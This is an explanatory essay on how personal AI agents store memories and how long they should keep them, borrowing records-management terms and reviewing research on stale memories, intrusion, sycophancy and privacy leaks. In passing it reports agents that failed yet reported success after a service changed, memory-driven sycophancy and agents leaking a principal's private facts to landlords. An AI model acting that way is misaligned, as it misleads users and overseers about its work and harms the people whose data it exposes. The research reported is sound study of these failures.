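# What a personal AI agent should remember, and for how long

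## How an agent's memory works, and the records terms used here

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks for one person, often over months or years. It drafts emails, fills in forms, books travel and follows projects, and it keeps notes about the person so that they don't have to explain everything again each time. Records management is the much older practice of deciding which documents an office keeps, for how long, and what happens to them afterwards. An agent that takes notes on someone for years requires the same decisions, and records managers already have terms for them.

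An agent's principal is the person it serves and acts for. Its provider is the company that runs it and usually holds its memory. Commercial agents now normally have memory turned on. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of the privacy risks of agent memory, lists seven agents with long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Replika. All but Mistral's have memory on unless the user opts out.

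### Why a model needs stored text

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. The model retains nothing from the exchange afterward, so even within a single conversation, the earlier messages have to be supplied from outside. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface to the company's Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The program can include earlier replies that Claude never wrote. With a beta feature, Anthropic's servers can store the conversation for the developer, still outside the model, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

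Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, starts each session with a fresh context window (the text a model can take in at one time), according to the company's *How Claude remembers your project*. Two kinds of file then fill part of that window: instructions the user wrote and notes the agent wrote for itself in earlier sessions.

An agent can "remember" in June what someone told it in March because a system stored some text in March and put it back into the prompt in June. Persistent memory is anything stored about the principal that the agent can use in a later session.

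### Writing, storing, retrieving and using

An example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) shows the whole cycle. A user corrects the agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The system may then condense these three episodes into a single statement that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY.

Saving the line is called the write, and the line is now a saved fact, meaning one short statement that the agent has written to its memory. *FORGETMENOT* distinguishes storage that the user starts, by telling the agent to remember something, from storage that the agent starts on its own. This write is the second kind, since nobody asked for it. The rules or training that determine what the agent saves are called its write control.

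Next, other software has to store the line, because the model cannot. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude requests a file operation, such as creating a note or replacing "blue" with "green" in a line about a favourite colour. The developer's application then carries it out on storage the developer controls. Storing also involves upkeep. According to Du, a well-designed system merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries, while a poor one just keeps adding them.

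Suppose that in April the principal asks for an invoice with payment due on the fourth of May. The system has to retrieve the line about dates. It may load all saved facts at the start of every session, which is simple and works while there are few of them. It may run a search, typically using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so it can find a note even when the wording differs from the request. Or the model may look through the saved files itself. In an example trace from Anthropic, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. Claude requests its memory directory, and the application returns the names of two files, one with service guidelines and one with refund policies. Claude reads the guidelines before starting on the ticket. It checks the directory first because Anthropic's system adds an instruction to the prompt to do so.

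In the last step, use, the model reads the line about dates in the prompt along with the request. It writes 4 May on the invoice as 04/05, which an American client would read as 5 April.

Perhaps all three corrections came in letters to family in Leeds, and the principal never meant the rule to cover American clients. The saved fact cannot settle this, because consolidation discarded the circumstances of the corrections. Provenance, the record of where a memory came from and what was later made from it, would settle it. The invoice belongs in that record too. It is a derived copy, which means anything produced from a stored item, such as a summary, an inference, a search index entry or a later reply. Correcting the saved fact does not change the invoice.

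Du writes the cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent has a memory *M* and receives an input *x*. The function *R* retrieves what is relevant to that input from memory, and the model *π* uses the input, the retrieved text and the current goals *g* to choose an action *a*. The function *U* then updates the memory using its old contents, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the world and any reward signal *r*. Mistakes persist because both equations use the old memory. A bad entry affects the action, which then affects the next write. Du warns that a single bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

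### Where information about a principal can sit

Saved facts are the most visible part of an agent's memory, and often a small part of what the provider holds.

| Place | What it holds | Does the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short statements, such as a preferred date format | Yes, often at the start of every session |
| Profile summary | A text about the principal that the system composes from many conversations and updates | Yes, usually in every new conversation |
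| Chat history | Transcripts of past conversations | In passages, when a search finds them |
| Search index | Encoded copies of notes or chats, arranged for lookup | The search software does; the model gets the passages it returns |
| The agent's own files | Working notes, daily logs, task lists | Some at the start, the rest on demand |
| Connected accounts | Email, calendars and documents in other services | On demand, while the connection lasts |
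| Provider logs and backups | Copies for debugging, safety review and recovery | No |
| Model weights | Whatever training on chats left behind | Not as text; they shape every reply |

Saved facts and profile summaries serve similar purposes, and providers have moved between them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT has an older system with an explicit list of items and a newer one that continually updates a broader summary. Claude has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older design that rebuilt one summary every 24 hours and a current one that saves separate topics during the conversation, so a deadline changed in one chat is already correct in the next. Individual items in a list are easier to date, trace and delete than sentences in a summary, each of which may draw on a dozen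 chats.

Chat history can influence an answer even when no fact has been saved. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a person who once mentions liking Thai food. ChatGPT may take that into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. Transcripts and saved facts are also stored separately. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, deleting a conversation does not by itself delete the memories that came out of it.

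OpenClaw, a personal agent, keeps its memory as plain text files in a folder, but saying that the agent "reads" these files can be misleading, because the model doesn't always receive everything in them. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, a file of preferences and a file of lasting facts and decisions load at the start of a session. Notes for today and yesterday load when the user opens a new session or resets the old one. Earlier daily notes stay on disk, and the model gets them only if a search finds them. Another file records the system's background tidying, mainly for people to review. If the file of lasting facts exceeds its size limit, the full file stays on disk, but the system shortens the copy that goes into the prompt. A principal who opens that file may therefore see lines that the model never receives. Anthropic states that Claude Code has a similar limit and loads only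 the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes.

According to OpenClaw, "There is no hidden state". That is true of the model, which has only what the system saved to disk, but slightly overstated for the disk itself. Besides the readable notes, the disk has a database that holds the search index and a list of candidates for promotion to long-term memory. OpenClaw also uses OpenAI's embeddings by default, so the text it indexes this way passes through OpenAI's servers even though the files stay local.

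Connected accounts let an agent read material that the principal never typed into a chat. OpenAI gives Gmail as an example for ChatGPT. Disconnecting the account ends future access, but past conversations that used its contents remain, so a single lookup can copy part of an email from someone's inbox into the provider's chat history.

The agent cannot draw on the provider's logs, so they don't affect the quality of its answers, but they matter in a data breach or a lawsuit. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. When a user of Claude's consumer plans deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*. But if automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.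 It keeps feedback that a user submits, and the data attached to it, for five years.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold information about a principal only if the provider trains on that person's chats. In both companies' consumer products, this depends on a setting. With the setting on, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of runs already under way or models already trained. Nobody can read the weights to find a line about Thai food. *FORGETMENOT* notes that removing information from them requires unlearning methods or direct edits to the model's parameters, while ordinary stored text needs only an expiry date or a filter.

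### The records vocabulary

The US National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) explains how federal agencies should handle their documents, and most of its terms suit any office. An office that hires a firm to repaint its building, for example, might sign a contract, agree by email to a higher price when the plaster turns out to be rotten, and then receive and pay invoices.

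A record is information in any format that the office creates or receives in the course of its business and keeps, or should keep, either as evidence of what the office did or because it is informative about people and things. The contract and the email about the plaster are both records. A photocopy that a clerk keeps for convenience is not, but it becomes one if the clerk writes an approval on it and sends it to accounts for payment. The National Archives judges a copy by how the office uses it, so a record need not be unique. By that test, a profile summary that an agent acts on is a record, even if the original transcripts still exist.

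A record series is a group of records that an office manages together because they serve the same activity or purpose, such as all its purchasing contracts. Rules apply to the whole series, so nobody has to consider each folder separately. An agent's memory could have series for travel bookings, writing preferences and health.

Every record has a life cycle. The office creates or receives it, uses and maintains it, and finally disposes of it in some way. The painting contract is in daily use while the painters are working, then sits in a cabinet.

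Appraisal is judging whether records are worth keeping, for whom and for how long. An accounts department needs invoices for an audit, and lawyers want a contract until the time limit for claims runs out. A historian will probably want neither, and the National Archives reports that the vast majority of federal records do not qualify for permanent preservation. Archivists have competing theories of how to appraise records, but they all have to judge who will use a record and for how long.

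The results go into a retention schedule, a table that gives each series its retention period and its final treatment. For example, a schedule might require purchasing contracts to be destroyed six years after final payment. These schedules have legal force in the federal government, where an agency may not destroy records without an approved schedule and must treat unscheduled records as permanent. An agent's memory file that no rule covers also stays in place, but only because nothing deletes it. Anthropic leaves retention in its memory tool to developers and advises them to periodically delete files that haven't been accessed in a long time.

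The cutoff is the date or event from which the retention period runs, which for the contract is the final payment. Some periods run from the creation of the record, as in "destroy when 3 years old", and these are easy to automate. Others run from a later event, which the system has to detect. The National Archives wants cutoffs clear enough for anyone to apply, "including a computer application". It is wary of the instruction "destroy when no longer needed", which leaves the decision to individual users, is hard to automate, and often leads to premature destruction or over-retention. Over-retention means keeping a record after its expected harm exceeds its expected use.

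Disposition is what the office does with a record when its retention period ends. For example, the office shreds the painting contract, but it would transfer an architect's drawings of the building to an archive if they had lasting historical value.

A legal hold suspends normal deletion because records may be needed in a legal matter. If the painters sue in the fifth year over the rotten plaster, the office must keep that file until the case is over, even if it was scheduled for shredding sooner. The National Archives treats a hold as a temporary extension of the retention period for litigation, audits and investigations. When a court orders the extension, the agency does not need the Archives' approval but must notify it within 30 days.

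### How far the comparison with an office goes

The mechanics of an agent's memory are quite similar to those of office records. Offices and agents both accumulate more items than anyone can judge one by one, so both need to group them into series. Both also make copies that outlive their originals. The National Archives sorts the information in a computer system into inputs, content and outputs, and requires a schedule for the outputs too, including query results, unless they are merely transitory. These categories fit an agent well, with chats as inputs, memory as content and invoices as outputs. An agent has an advantage over a filing room because software can attach a date, a source and a series to each entry as it writes it, and check them all every night.

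*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that the literature concentrates on accumulating and retrieving stored information, with less on governing or discarding it. Records management has concentrated on governing and discarding information, so its methods could help with agents' memory.

The fit is worse when it comes to whom the records are about. Federal records document an agency's work and belong to the government, not to individuals. The National Archives classes diaries, private correspondence and rough notes that nobody else relied on as personal materials, and tells employees to keep them apart from the records. An agent's memory consists largely of such personal materials. Under one of the guide's tests, a document that the employee is free to destroy at will is also unlikely to be a record. So the schedule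 is worth borrowing, but the values behind it need adjusting. An agency keeps evidence partly so that others can hold it to account, which is a reason to destroy records slowly. That reason may apply to a note that the agent spent the principal's money, but it doesn't apply to a note about someone's taste in food.

Custody also differs. In the painting example, one office writes, uses, stores and is responsible for the file. With a commercial agent, the principal supplies the information and the provider stores it, and the provider also has its own uses for it, such as debugging, safety review and, where the settings allow, training. At work, the organisation may be a third party. Anthropic explains that on Claude's business plans, an organisation's owner can turn memory off for everyone. Entries already saved stay in storage, and the people they describe can't view or delete them in their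 settings until the owner turns memory back on. Agents like OpenClaw keep their files in the user's own folder, which makes them closer to a private diary.

The most important difference is that an agent acts on its records without being asked, whereas a contract in a filing cabinet goes unused until someone takes it out. Ding and colleagues argue that lasting memory gives stored information authority over later behaviour. A preference can silently fill in the details of a booking. A saved credential can go on granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. They therefore count permissions, open commitments and the triggers that tell an agent when to act unprompted as part of memory, along with facts about a person. They would have designers ask two questions about each item that a retention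 schedule does not cover: what permits it to influence an action, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment.

An out-of-date instruction in an agent's memory keeps producing actions, unlike an out-of-date contract in a filing cabinet. OpenClaw therefore asks for more detail in any note that affects the agent's later actions: the condition under which it applies, when it expires, what to avoid, and who it came from if that affects trust. One of its sample notes tells the agent not to edit a piece of software from the current thread until a migration plan arrives from another session. In records terms, that note includes its own cutoff. The note still depends on the model to comply, so for firm limits OpenClaw directs users to approval settings and sandboxing, because memory "does not enforce policy".

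## How old and surplus memories make answers worse

A principal's old notes can reach the wrong people and make the agent's answers worse. These are better reasons for a provider to delete them than saving money, since storage is cheap. Knowing more about someone often helps the agent serve them, but any memory the system puts in the prompt can influence the answer, even if it is wrong, out of date or irrelevant.

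### Agents that copy their own mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when an agent keeps a record of every task it performs. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and performed 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. Before each task, the system retrieved the one to four most similar past tasks from the store and added them to the prompt as worked examples.

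The runs differed in what the agent kept afterward. A coarse filter kept work that a language model rated as good. A strict filter compared the work with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. In the last row of the table, the system also deleted records that it had rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. Brackets show the number of records at the end.

| What the agent kept | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
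|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| What passed the coarse filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| What passed the strict filter | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict filter plus deletion | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Two of the agents did worse when they kept every record than when they added no new ones, and the third did about the same. With the strict filter and deletion, all three did better than when they kept everything, while storing a small fraction of the records.

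The explanation is a tendency that Xiong and colleagues call experience following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This is useful when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. The system then stores the new output too, so the agent has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task. As the store grows, a close match becomes more likely, so the copying gets stronger.

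To isolate the effect of the errors, they reran the driving agent with the correct path in every example it retrieved. The agent immediately did better than the ordinary version, and its lead kept growing under the store-everything policy and the coarse filter. In another run, they added noise to the starting examples and stopped the agent from storing new ones. Its performance still dropped quickly, within 500 tasks.

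A personal agent could go wrong in the same way with the invoice to an American client that gave 4 May as 04/05. If it keeps that invoice as a model for later ones, the next American client will probably get the same date format.

I think the driving results suggest that the problem is mostly the errors among the records, not the number of records, since with every example corrected, the full store did about as well as the coarsely filtered one.

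The surplus records did not help much either. When the system deleted only records it had not retrieved recently, the strictly filtered stores shrank by more than half, and no agent's score fell by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Even a sound memory can mislead an agent. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent passed three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. Among the possible causes it lists is that the agent followed a sound memory when a better-fitting one was available.

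The strict filter used an answer key, which a personal agent doesn't have. The closest substitute is the principal's corrections, which are patchy. A poor filter can also delete the wrong records. When Xiong and colleagues used the coarse filter to decide which records had led to bad results, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### Facts that have stopped being true

Suppose an agent has stored "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If someone asks which team Sagan rides for now, both statements match the question about equally well, so a similarity search doesn't favor the newer one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) ran this test on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. An ordinary embedding search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

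Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, up from 46.4%. Answers did not improve as much, because the models still received the old version alongside the new one. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7%, while that of the smaller Qwen2.5 14B fell from 55.8% to 32.9%.

Murshed then compared two systems that always returned the same statement first and differed only in what came after it. Qwen2.5 answered 32.7% of the questions correctly when old versions appeared further down the list, and 98.3% when they didn't. GLM-4.6 answered 68.4% correctly with the old versions and 97.9% without them. An old fact in the prompt can therefore lead to wrong answers even when the right answer is listed above it.

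Dating each statement is an easy remedy for this simple kind of staleness. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, Qwen2.5 scored 98.3% with or without the old versions, and GLM-4.6 came within 1.5 points of doing equally well. But some memory software makes this hard. Mem0, a widely used package, returns memories without a date of validity. Graphiti marks outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks. In a smaller test on 150 facts, taking the marks into account raised the accuracy of the answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

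People often don't tell an agent that a fact has changed. A user might say that they cycle to work every day, then mention months later that they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but the agent should stop planning bicycle commutes. In records management terms, the broken leg is the event that sets the cutoff for the cycling note, and the agent has to infer this.

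*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such scenarios, with each pair of messages buried in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In half of the scenarios, the new message concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the broken leg. Each scenario comes with three requests. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a week's commute plan, that the agent can answer well only if it accounts for the change.

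In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute and the second for knock-on changes.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
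| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as out of date, but it still went along with most requests that assumed the fact was current. With LightMem, a memory system, the search retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, yet the model answered more than half of those wrongly. The problem started when the new message arrived. LightMem often retrieved the old entry for comparison but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store.

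CUPMem, a prototype by the same team, makes that judgement when it saves the new message, and also looks for related entries the change might affect. It did far better on the first two kinds of request but still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests, so marking a memory as outdated doesn't ensure that the agent plans around the change.

The low scores on false premises probably overstate the problem somewhat. If a principal says today that they ride every day, an agent might reasonably believe this fresh evidence. Some of the inferences expected of the agent are also weak. In one scenario, dry heat drives a bark scorpion indoors and into the boot of a person living in Portland, and the agent is supposed to conclude that the person has moved, though they could be on holiday.

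An agent's knowledge of how to do things can also become outdated. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on small synthetic services that changed without notice. After using a service successfully, agents stopped checking their results. When the service changed, they failed but reported success, and when the documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. Similarly, if an airline switched its booking form from day-first to month-first dates, an agent with a saved routine could book the wrong day and confirm the trip. In the tests, checking the stored result reliably prevented such failures but required extra model calls, while version labels and pointers to the documentation were not reliable safeguards.

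### Stored traits in unrelated answers

A memory can be true and current and still have no place in an answer. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, put 1,700 questions to models with and without memory systems. They penalised answers that brought in the user's traits for no reason, deferred to the user too much, or kept returning to the same few details. Every memory system they tried lowered the score:

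| Model | Score without memory | Score with memory, by system | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 40.5 to 56.0 | 33% to 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 33.1 to 52.1 | 26% to 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.9 | 34.3 to 47.7 | 35% to 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 35.1 to 46.4 | 37% to 52% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that knows nothing about a user cannot bring their hobbies into an answer. Comparing memory systems with each other is more informative. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.9% on a separate test of recall, against 48.7% for plain search over past chats. But on *OP-Bench* plain search did better, at 56.0 against 41.9. A developer who chose between the two by recall score alone would have picked the one that intrudes more.

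Hu and colleagues trace the intrusions to two causes. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing in the store was relevant. The models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention, per token, as the question itself. (Attention is the weighting inside a model that determines how much each part of the prompt affects the output.)

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which memories from one part of life could leak into a question about another. The median model failed in 53% of cases. Memories about education intruded on health questions most often, in about 61% of cases. When the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, failure rates fell by a factor of two to twelve, so the content of the memories mattered, not just their presence.

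Those rates describe hard cases rather than daily use. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, and counted a case as failed if any one of three attempts went wrong. The damage looks much smaller on ordinary test questions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) added irrelevant user profiles to standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and found that accuracy fell by at most 4.3%. More often, the models answered correctly but needlessly worked the user's background into an explanation or turned a plain factual reply into personal advice. OpenAI's models were fairly good at avoiding this, and Google's Gemini models were worse.

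### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them instead of giving accurate answers or honest advice. Models do this even without memory, so the question is how much memory increases it.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The changes below are in percentage points.

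| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came from the chat histories, so they can't have contained more information, yet they had a much larger effect on three models. This is probably partly because each profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Some of the rise in sycophancy has nothing to do with the user, since synthetic chats with no personal details raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study used its own simple method of building profiles because the companies' developer interfaces didn't include their commercial memory features.

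Memory can also make answers to factual questions less accurate. In one example from *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user mentions learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of such questions correctly without memory, but only 56.3% to 63.4% depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to between 26% and 36%.

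*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) provides contrary evidence. In its tests on philosophy and law questions, users stated a wrong opinion during the conversation. For eight of nine models, adding personal information about the user made no significant difference to how often the model agreed. On the philosophy questions, the stated opinion lowered accuracy by 14 points on average without personal information and by 15 points with it.

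These results are compatible if the harm comes from the wrong belief, whether the user has just typed it or the system has retrieved it from storage. If so, a note that someone is a nurse from Ohio has little effect on factual accuracy, while a note about their vaccine beliefs could have a large one. A stored belief also comes back in later conversations where the user hasn't mentioned it. The effect may extend to what people learn. In a simulation in *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), artificial learners learned facts less accurately from a personalised model than from an ordinary one.

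### What better models and better retrieval have fixed

Many of these experiments used models that are now old. Some newer models do better on particular tests but still fail others. GPT 5.1 showed no significant rise in sycophancy in the study by Jain and colleagues. In *PersistBench*, GPT-5.2 let irrelevant memories leak into its answers in only 4% of the hard cases, but it failed 59% of the sycophancy cases (the median was about 98%) and did not make full use of relevant memories in 23% of the cases that called for them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of relevant memories in only 2% of those cases, but it leaked irrelevant ones in 18% of the hard cases and failed 87.5% of the sycophancy cases. Pulipaka and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger models or from models that reason at length before answering.

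Later models still have trouble. On three tests of restraint in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% with the user's full history in the prompt and 71.0% with a text memory. *BlindToChange* (2026) concerns facts about the world rather than about a user, but the pattern resembles the one in *STALE*. When asked directly whether a person had died, agents working at high effort almost always found out. When a question depended on the death but didn't ask about it, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points, and agents routinely recommended dead people. Most of these failures happened because the agent never checked its assumption. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest accuracy on these indirect questions when all the models ran in the same software.

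*The Memory Trap* (2026) tested the notes that models save when a user says something like "you should prioritize speed here". Only 22% of GPT-5.6's notes of this kind tied the priority to the task at hand, and just 6% of the Claude models' notes did. GPT-5.6 is the newest model in these studies, though no longer OpenAI's latest. In later sessions, the notes raised its rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons, for example from 18% to 30% and from 7% to 29%. With full transcripts of the same sessions instead of notes, the rate stayed close to what it was without memory. Transcripts keep the word "here", which notes tend to omit, much as the saved fact about DD/MM/YYYY omitted the circumstances of the date corrections.

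Better retrieval helps most when the wrong memory reaches the model, but errors often occur even when the right one does. With Qwen3-8B and three common memory systems, Xiang and colleagues found that 61–62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Stricter retrieval can also exclude useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for including a memory until leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed 97% of the cases in which a memory would have helped, up from 20%. Using a second model to choose the memories had smaller effects. Leakage fell to 31%, failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy hardly changed.

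Instructions have a similar trade-off. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate helped it when memory conflicted with evidence, but made it 13 to 21 points worse at using memories the user would have wanted it to use. Asking "Are you sure?" mostly made things worse. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) tested a more elaborate fix, built with GPT-5.5-family models, to catch outdated assumptions in replies. It did not significantly improve accuracy on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

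Removing outdated facts works well if the system knows which ones they are. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) gave three models sets of about ten memories, correctly labelled as current or outdated. Dropping the outdated ones raised accuracy by 17.5 to 23.4 points. In a smaller test where about half of the labels were wrong, dropping the facts labelled outdated lowered accuracy by around 18 points. Wrongly deleting a current fact did more harm than wrongly keeping an old one, so Vinayaka recommends keeping everything, without labels, unless the developer has checked how often the system drops facts it needs. Where a reliable date is available, showing it beside each fact avoids much of this risk, at least for facts that have one current value, like Sagan's team.

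## How stored facts reach the wrong people

Recording the date of a stored fact helps an agent stop relying on it once it is no longer true, but true facts can also do harm if they reach the wrong people. Agents draft letters, answer emails and fill in forms, so they can pass stored facts about their principal to a landlord, an employer or a bank. The principal may not notice until after the agent has sent the message.

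### Contextual integrity

Most research on such leaks relies on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply when it is used elsewhere. Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, for example through video cameras and shopper cards, when people haven't kept anything secret.

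*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) divides a norm of this kind into five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient. Nissenbaum calls this condition the transmission principle, and "in confidence" is a common one. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information and its subject are the same, but the sender and recipient are new and the doctor has broken the condition.

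The norm serves medicine as well as the patient. People who expect their employer to hear about an illness may lie to their doctor or stay away, harming their own health and sometimes other people's. The same purpose can favour disclosure, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials. Privacy in this sense means that information goes where it should, not that it is kept secret or that as little as possible is collected.

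Researchers disagree about how well the theory fits AI agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes one position that the theory must be abandoned because there are no well-defined norms yet for what agents do. This is a fair worry about what people tell their agents, which has few precedents. It applies less to what agents tell other people, since the norms for a letter to a landlord are much the same whether a person or an agent drafts it.

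### One fact, from disclosure to leak

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a typical case: someone shares medical information to get health advice, and the system later uses it in an email to a colleague. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) found that models made this kind of mistake with the details of invented people, including a nurse with a suspended licence.

Suppose the nurse first mentioned the suspension when asking the agent for help with a notice from the licensing board, and the agent saved it with its start date, 15 September 2024. The test begins with that fact already stored. The model had to write to the nurse's landlord to negotiate lease terms, with all the stored facts in its prompt. In the letter, it told the landlord that the South Carolina Board of Nursing had suspended the nurse's licence on that date. A landlord could easily take that as a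 reason to refuse.

| Part of the norm | Asking for help with the notice | Letter to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The nurse | The nurse |
| Type of information | A suspended licence | A suspended licence |
| Sender | The nurse | The agent, writing as the nurse |
| Recipient | The agent, as a helper with a legal problem | The landlord |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get advice | None that the nurse agreed to |

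The saved fact kept only the top two rows. It did not record who had told whom, or why, so the model had to infer the norm from the content. A single memory shared across all tasks always creates this problem, because it brings facts from every part of a person's life into each task and drops the details that would show where each fact belongs.

### How often models leak stored facts

The *CIMemories* test used ten fictional people, each with about 147 facts from nine areas of life such as health, finance and housing. The researchers wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a recipient, such as a loan application to a bank officer. GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering in turn as someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three answers agreed. On average, about 7 facts were necessary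 for a task and about 84 were inappropriate.

In the table, a fact counts as leaked if the model stated it in full in a message where it didn't belong, in any of the five attempts at any task.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
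| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out the most information that the recipient needed. GPT-5's score may be slightly better than it should be, because GPT-5 also supplied the labels.

The leaks accumulated with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The total can only go up, because a fact that has leaked once stays leaked, but that is also how it works for a real principal, whose landlord can't unlearn something. If a fact has a probability *p* of slipping into any one message, and the messages are independent, its chance of getting out at least once in *n* messages is

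$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each message has about a 33% chance of leaking at least once over 40 messages. GPT-5 also leaked different facts when it received the same prompt again, so a user who checks one message and finds no leak learns little about whether the next one will leak.

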